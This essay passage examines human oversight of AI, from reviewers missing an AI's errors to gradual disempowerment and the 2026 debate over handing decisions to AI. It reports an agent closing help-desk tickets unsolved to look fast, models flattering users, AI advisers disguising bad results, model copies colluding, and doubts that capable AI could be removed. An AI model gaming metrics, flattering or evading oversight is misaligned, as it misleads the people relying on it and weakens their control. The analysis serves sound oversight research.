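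Knowing that an AI can be misleading is a weak safeguard. Jain and colleagues warned their raters in several places that the AI's output could mislead them, but some forms of AI help still made the raters less accurate when the AI was wrong. A company could display similar warnings and still have reviewers who catch very few errors.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the article's start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The regulation cites delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities. It also relaxed a general duty on AI training, so companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

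### Whether review rules excuse bad systems

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules like these can do harm even when organisations follow them. His criticism, as summarised by Sterz and colleagues, draws on an analysis of 41 policy documents from around the world. Many of the policies rely on people to correct an algorithm's mistakes, although there is little evidence that people can do so reliably. Requiring human oversight can therefore make a flawed system look acceptable. For example, a city that couldn't otherwise defend an unreliable tool for detecting benefit fraud might adopt it on the grounds that an official can overrule it. If the official rarely catches the tool's mistakes, the rule has helped the city introduce it without making it any safer.

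Green wants institutions to show that people can oversee a system before they rely on oversight to justify using it. This is a fair demand, given how often reviewers in experiments have missed an AI's mistakes. It means treating human review as a safety claim that needs evidence. It doesn't require removing the reviewers, since an unreliable tool with no one checking it could be worse. AI auditors should have to meet the same standard, because they could just as easily make a bad system look respectable.

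In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) accepts that human oversight is unreliable but thinks regulators and researchers focus too narrowly on one person and one machine. In Banks's view, a professional's expertise depends on dealings with colleagues, the system's developers and the people the decisions affect. A benefits official who talks to claimants may learn that the fraud tool keeps flagging people who have just moved house. An official who also talks to the developers can get the tool fixed instead of overruling the same mistake every week.

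Banks warns that AI may weaken these relationships, because an official who gets a confident answer from a machine has less reason to ask a colleague. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and worries that professionals who get used to this will become less tolerant of criticism.

Banks's essay argues that better relationships help people catch more mistakes, which is plausible, but it doesn't test the claim. Navigation crews catch errors partly because each sailor knows the others' jobs, while the physicians who missed an AI system's decline had no such team. But colleagues can also influence one another, and the gains from majority voting in Jain and colleagues' study came from people who judged each sentence separately. Reviewers may do best to decide independently before they talk.

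### Redesigning the clerk's desk

These findings suggest four changes to the clerk's job, though the evidence for them is uneven.

| Change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| She reviews 40 requests a day, with 12 minutes for each | Tested, with mixed results: giving people selected cases helped with fact-checking but added little or nothing across more varied tasks |
| She sees the invoice, contract and delivery record without the agent's verdict | Tested: evidence alone helped newer raters, but not practised ones |
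| The company plants false invoices among the real ones | Tested as a way to measure reviewers, but largely untested as a way to make them catch more of an AI's real mistakes |
| She regularly handles some requests without AI | Largely untested as a remedy: the colonoscopy study found a decline in unaided performance but didn't try to reverse it |

How well the first change works depends on which 40 requests she gets. If the agent sends only those it is unsure about, she will never see its confident mistakes. The company could instead send her mostly the requests on which it stands to lose the most, such as large payments or payments to a supplier whose bank details have just changed, since choosing these doesn't require the agent to know when it is wrong. Adding a few requests chosen at random would help show whether the others can safely go unchecked. For the largest payments, the company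 could ask three people to decide separately, which costs more but is well supported by the fact-checking results.

Showing the clerk original documents helps only if she can get them independently of the agent. If the agent chooses which pages of the contract she sees, it can mislead her even without giving a verdict. She should be able to open the whole contract and call the supplier on a number that didn't come from the agent.

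Planted errors could also serve as training. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who encountered a system's errors during training became better at spotting them later. The clerk would need to find out afterwards which false invoices she had missed, and the company would have to make sure none of them was actually paid.

The case for practice without AI rests mostly on common sense. Jain and colleagues' raters improved from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and last rounds, but many had worked with AI help along the way, so the gain is evidence for practice in general. Unaided practice is also the easiest of the four changes to cut. If the clerk spends one day a month checking invoices by hand, the company loses a day of faster work and may not see the benefit until the agent fails.

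## Whether people can set the aims of systems more capable than they are

The clerk's company also has directors, who decide what it sells and how much risk it takes. Most of them couldn't do the clerk's job, let alone the AI agent's, but they can shut the agent down and buy another. The locus of authority is where a society decides what its problem-solving is for, and where it can stop or replace whoever does the work. It can be separate from the locus of intelligence, because AI systems could do a society's most capable thinking while people still chose which problems to work on.

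There is a familiar argument that people could keep setting the aims of AI systems more capable than they are. Voters choose governments whose economists know far more than they do. Juries decide fraud trials after listening to accountants, and boards dismiss chief executives who understand the business better than any director. These arrangements work because the people in charge can recognise bad results, hear rival advisers and replace the person doing the work. If people can do the same with AI, they can keep authority over it without being more capable than it is.

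One weakness of the comparison with human experts is that a system better than people at everything would be a new kind of expert. An economist knows more than a voter about economics, but probably not about nursing or plumbing, and has to live in the same country afterwards. Each part of the argument therefore needs to be checked separately.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) gives employers and employees, shareholders and managers, and citizens and their representatives as examples. The principal-agent problem is that the agent may do something the principal wouldn't have chosen, and the principal may be unable to tell.

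*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a good example. A manager tells an AI agent to "resolve tickets quickly" at a help desk, and the agent closes customers' requests without solving them. The manager sees a short queue, while the customers still have broken software. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the cost of such problems into three parts:

agency cost = monitoring + bonding + residual loss

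Suppose the false closures cost the company $1,000 a day. The manager pays someone $200 a day to phone a sample of customers, which is monitoring. She also stops the agent from closing a request until the customer confirms the repair. This is bonding, and the delays cost $100 a day. The remaining false closures cost $150 a day, which is the residual loss, so the total agency cost is $450 a day. The agent is worth having if it saves the company more than that.

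This can happen even if the agent has no bad intentions. *Relative Principals* points out that hidden information can cause trouble even when both sides have the same incentives, as when a technician sincerely believes that a restart fixed the fault. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that even access to an AI agent's internal states wouldn't reliably reveal what it intends. Monitoring also takes substantial resources, and if it took none, there would be little reason to delegate.

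*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that a very capable agent can be worth using even if its aims are somewhat wrong, because it can reach opportunities that the person using it can't. For example, an investor who could make $100 alone might prefer a fund that makes $200 and wastes a fifth of it. This reasoning justifies handing over one decision, but an investor who repeats it every time the fund improves could end up handing over everything, including the ability to take the money back.

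### Recognising bad results

People can often judge work that they couldn't have done. A patient, for example, knows whether the pain has gone. How much this helps people set the aims of more capable systems depends on how often they judge correctly.

Suppose a town council has a planning adviser, human or AI. Each year it keeps the adviser if the results look good and otherwise picks a new one at random. Let g be the share of candidates who are good, and q the chance that the council judges the year's results correctly. Over many years, the share of the time that the council has a good adviser is

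qg / (qg + (1 − q)(1 − g))

| How often the council judges correctly | If half the candidates are good | If a fifth are good |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 70% | 70% | 37% |
| 90% | 90% | 69% |

The formula doesn't include how much the council knows about planning, so the council doesn't need that knowledge as long as it can tell good results from bad. But a more capable adviser could change how well the council judges, either by explaining the results more clearly or by more skilfully making a bad year look good. If the adviser fools the council more than half the time, the council would do better to pick a new adviser at random every year.

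The formula also assumes that results arrive within a year and that the town survives any bad results. But a pension plan may take 30 years to fail. People may also miss failures that happen quickly, as most of the physicians did when their heart-sounds AI became unreliable.

*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) offers a reasonable standard for such cases. It argues that delegation needs "a usable chain of understanding", so that those affected can get reasons for a decision, refuse it or have it revised. People don't have to be able to reproduce an expert's work to meet this standard. Voters already depend on such a chain, which runs through journalists, auditors, academics and opposition parties. The chain would be much less useful if all these groups got their understanding from the same AI system.

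### Rival advisers and replacements

An adviser can mislead people by leaving things out, without saying anything false. Competition between advisers is one remedy. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) describes work by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, who found that advocates for opposite sides each give a slanted account, but their rivalry limits the harm.

Copies of one AI model can provide some of this benefit. Telling one copy to attack a plan can expose flaws that the copy defending it left out, but not flaws that the model can't detect. Suppose a model misses 20 of every 100 serious flaws, 15 because it can never detect them and 5 by chance. A second copy would catch nearly all of the 5 and none of the 15. If the second model were instead a different one, equally good but with unrelated mistakes, the two together would miss only about 4 of the 100. Pairs of models from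 different companies fall somewhere in between, since their mistakes are often similar.

Hearing both sides doesn't guarantee a better decision, either, as the fact-checking experiments showed. Copies of a model may also co-operate too readily, which is useful when they work together but not when they are meant to oppose each other.

Replacing the agent also requires real alternatives. If every candidate for planning adviser is a copy of the same model, they are all equally good or bad, so replacing one with another changes nothing. The council must also be able to manage without an adviser during the change. A hospital whose doctors no longer plan treatments themselves can't switch off its planning system for a month while it looks for another.

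Boards can also usually count on a dismissed chief executive to leave, but nobody can yet promise that much more capable AI could be removed as reliably. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

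### When the advice shapes the aims

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which, according to *Behavioural feasible set*, goes to whoever controls information and initiative. An AI system that chooses which options a minister sees may have much of the real authority, even if the minister makes every final decision. The trial of 50 analysts showed how easily this can happen when several options are defensible.

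Advice can also change what people want. A retired teacher might ask an AI system to help manage her savings so that she can leave money to the town library. If, after a year of conversations, she would rather travel and the system plans excellent trips, she passes the steering test because the outcome follows her wishes. But that result is misleading if her new wishes came from the system.

People can be influenced and still keep authority over their aims, since friends and books change those aims all the time. It matters whether she would have reached a similar view with different advisers, and whether she would still accept the change if she knew how it came about. Experiments like the one on the analysts can show how much depends on the adviser, but they get harder if a whole society relies on a few similar models, because there would be no comparison group left.

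### Gradual disempowerment

So far the argument has assumed that institutions will go on letting people set their aims. In 2025 Jan Kulveit, who also co-wrote *Cyborg Periods*, and several colleagues gave a reason to doubt this. They call the danger gradual disempowerment, and their argument has six steps:

1. Governments, economies and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
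2. People keep them in line partly by explicit choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because institutions need human work and co-operation.
3. As AI replaces that work, the need for people weakens, and their explicit choices lose force too. Someone without wages, for example, has less to spend.
4. Institutions already have some incentives to act against people's interests, and AI will help them follow those incentives more effectively.
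5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying for laws that favour automation.
6. People could therefore lose control of their future, perhaps permanently, without any AI system seizing power.

The second step is the most original. A government that wants to clear a village has to find police officers, drivers and clerks who will do it, and each of them can refuse. If machines do all of those jobs, citizens lose that protection even if no law is repealed. Countries that rely on oil revenue may already show a milder form of this problem, since governments that don't need taxes from their citizens have less reason to listen to them.

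People can also lose power while keeping their legal rights. In a podcast interview with Wilbin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, points out that English aristocrats owned the land and had political connections, yet largely missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. He also notes that kings who once held absolute power became figureheads. But kings lost power through violent conflict as well as slow change. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and a later revolution drove out James II.

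The falling human share of the work doesn't prove the argument by itself, because people could do 1% of the work and still own all the machines. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes AI systems gaining power from people losing it, and asks whether the second would follow from the first.

### Owners, voters and resistance

Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, makes several objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. His main economic objection is that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. He therefore expects power to become concentrated in a few people's hands rather than lost by everyone. He guesses that it is about ten times less likely that everyone will lose power even though AI is technically aligned than that either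 extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI will occur.

Defenders of the paper reply that legal ownership may bring little control. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't decide how to spend the money it collects. Property rights also depend on a state to enforce them. Workers who lose their savings can still earn wages, but people who live entirely on investments would have no income if they lost them. These are good replies, but they make it harder to explain who does end up in control, and the objection still applies to anyone who has both wealth and political power.

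Human authority over AI is not much comfort to most people if a few dozen owners and officials set the aims of every system, because almost nobody has a share in that authority.

Davidson also asks how these leaders could lose control if truthful AI advisers would warn them. The answer depends on whom the AI is aligned with. A government's AI might serve the institution, including its budget, procedures and survival, without serving any particular minister or citizen. Leaders might also understand the warning but carry on because slowing down alone would mean losing to a rival. Davidson thinks the rivals could probably co-ordinate, since there are few leading companies and countries and AI could help them negotiate.

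Another objection is that people can fix the problems as they appear, because the process is slow. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* explains why this could fail. People might use the state to protect their economic position, but companies that profit from replacing them would use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion. By the time the problem was obvious, the people who wanted to fix it might no longer be able to.

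*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a form of corporation for AI agents, argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Jedlička (2026) goes further in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. They include feedback that makes each problem worse but hardly any that would slow it down, treating societies as though they would not organise against disaster. In Jedlička's view, the expectation of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

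This is a convincing criticism of the forecast, and recent opposition to AI supports it. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a survey in which 57% of Americans opposed having a data centre built in their community. But resistance also depends on leverage. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so the automation that gives people a reason to resist could also take away one of their best ways of resisting. Votes don't depend on employers needing workers, so they become more important as other kinds of leverage weaken.

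Davidson constructs a version of the argument that he finds more convincing than he expected. In it, AI systems don't seek power but are somewhat misaligned, and many companies compete to sell them. Better advice is available, but most people don't want it. They choose flattering assistants that play down the long-term risks, and come to believe that it is fine for AI to pursue its own projects. This fits the evidence that people can be happy with advisers that steer them wrong.

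### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. He argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, so if AI were truly aligned, keeping it from making decisions could be a grave mistake. The companies building the most capable systems began arguing about this publicly in November 2026.

On 25 November the news site Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Citing people familiar with internal discussions, it reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that people will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, if they can do so safely. Supporters of this view argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. Likewise, they argue, if AI can cure diseases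 or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it take control becomes irrational or even unethical.

Critics quoted in the report think giving up some decisions would lead to giving up free will. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, said people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

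Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the idea the same day and called it absurd to attribute it to him. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he distinguishes between automating tasks and handing over government. He thinks it is often desirable to let AI drive a car or design a cancer drug, because this could save many lives, but he wants AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Castro reports that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which faster decisions don't justify giving up self-determination. He would also slow or stop some automation, including AI that builds its successors without adequate human supervision. Axios stood by its report.

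Amodei had said before that there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. His argument for human authority is better than one based on people's ability, because a claim about ability could become false with the next model.

His distinction between tasks and government is harder to apply. Suppose a ministry asks AI to assess benefit claims, then to forecast what the benefits will cost, and later to draft rules that would keep the cost down. Each of these is a task, but a system that does all of them is doing much of the governing. The minister still has formal authority, but could easily have little real influence over decisions.

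Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. The criticism has some merit, but his own company is also automating increasingly complex work. The companies' stated positions are more alike than this dispute makes them seem, and none of them has explained in detail where automation should stop.

On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for humans always to retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister’s Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives two main reasons. AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction, in ways that people can't fully understand or be sure of controlling. Burnham also believes that elected governments serving the public should shape its future. He wants the G20, a group of major economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

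- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These would help people recognise bad results, get independent advice and intervene, which is much of what a board needs to control a chief executive. But they wouldn't make institutions keep needing people, so they don't answer the argument about gradual disempowerment.

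The writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that anyone knows how to keep people permanently in control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, opposes a handover and notes that Amodei has consistently rejected one in public. But the suggested alternatives all seem to Mowshowitz either worse or too unstable to last. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, for example, wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. This would require a limit on how fast AI improves, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Organisations that rely more on AI may also outcompete those that hold back. Not building superintelligent AI is the only plan Mowshowitz knows of that avoids a handover and isn't at least as bad.

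This is an argument by elimination, so a single workable alternative would defeat it. It also concerns superintelligence, so it doesn't show that a hospital board will lose control of the systems it buys this year. But it does show that the promises of permanent human control include no way to stop those who give up control from gaining an advantage over those who keep it. If Mowshowitz is right, Burnham's principle would have to include limits on which AI systems anyone may build.
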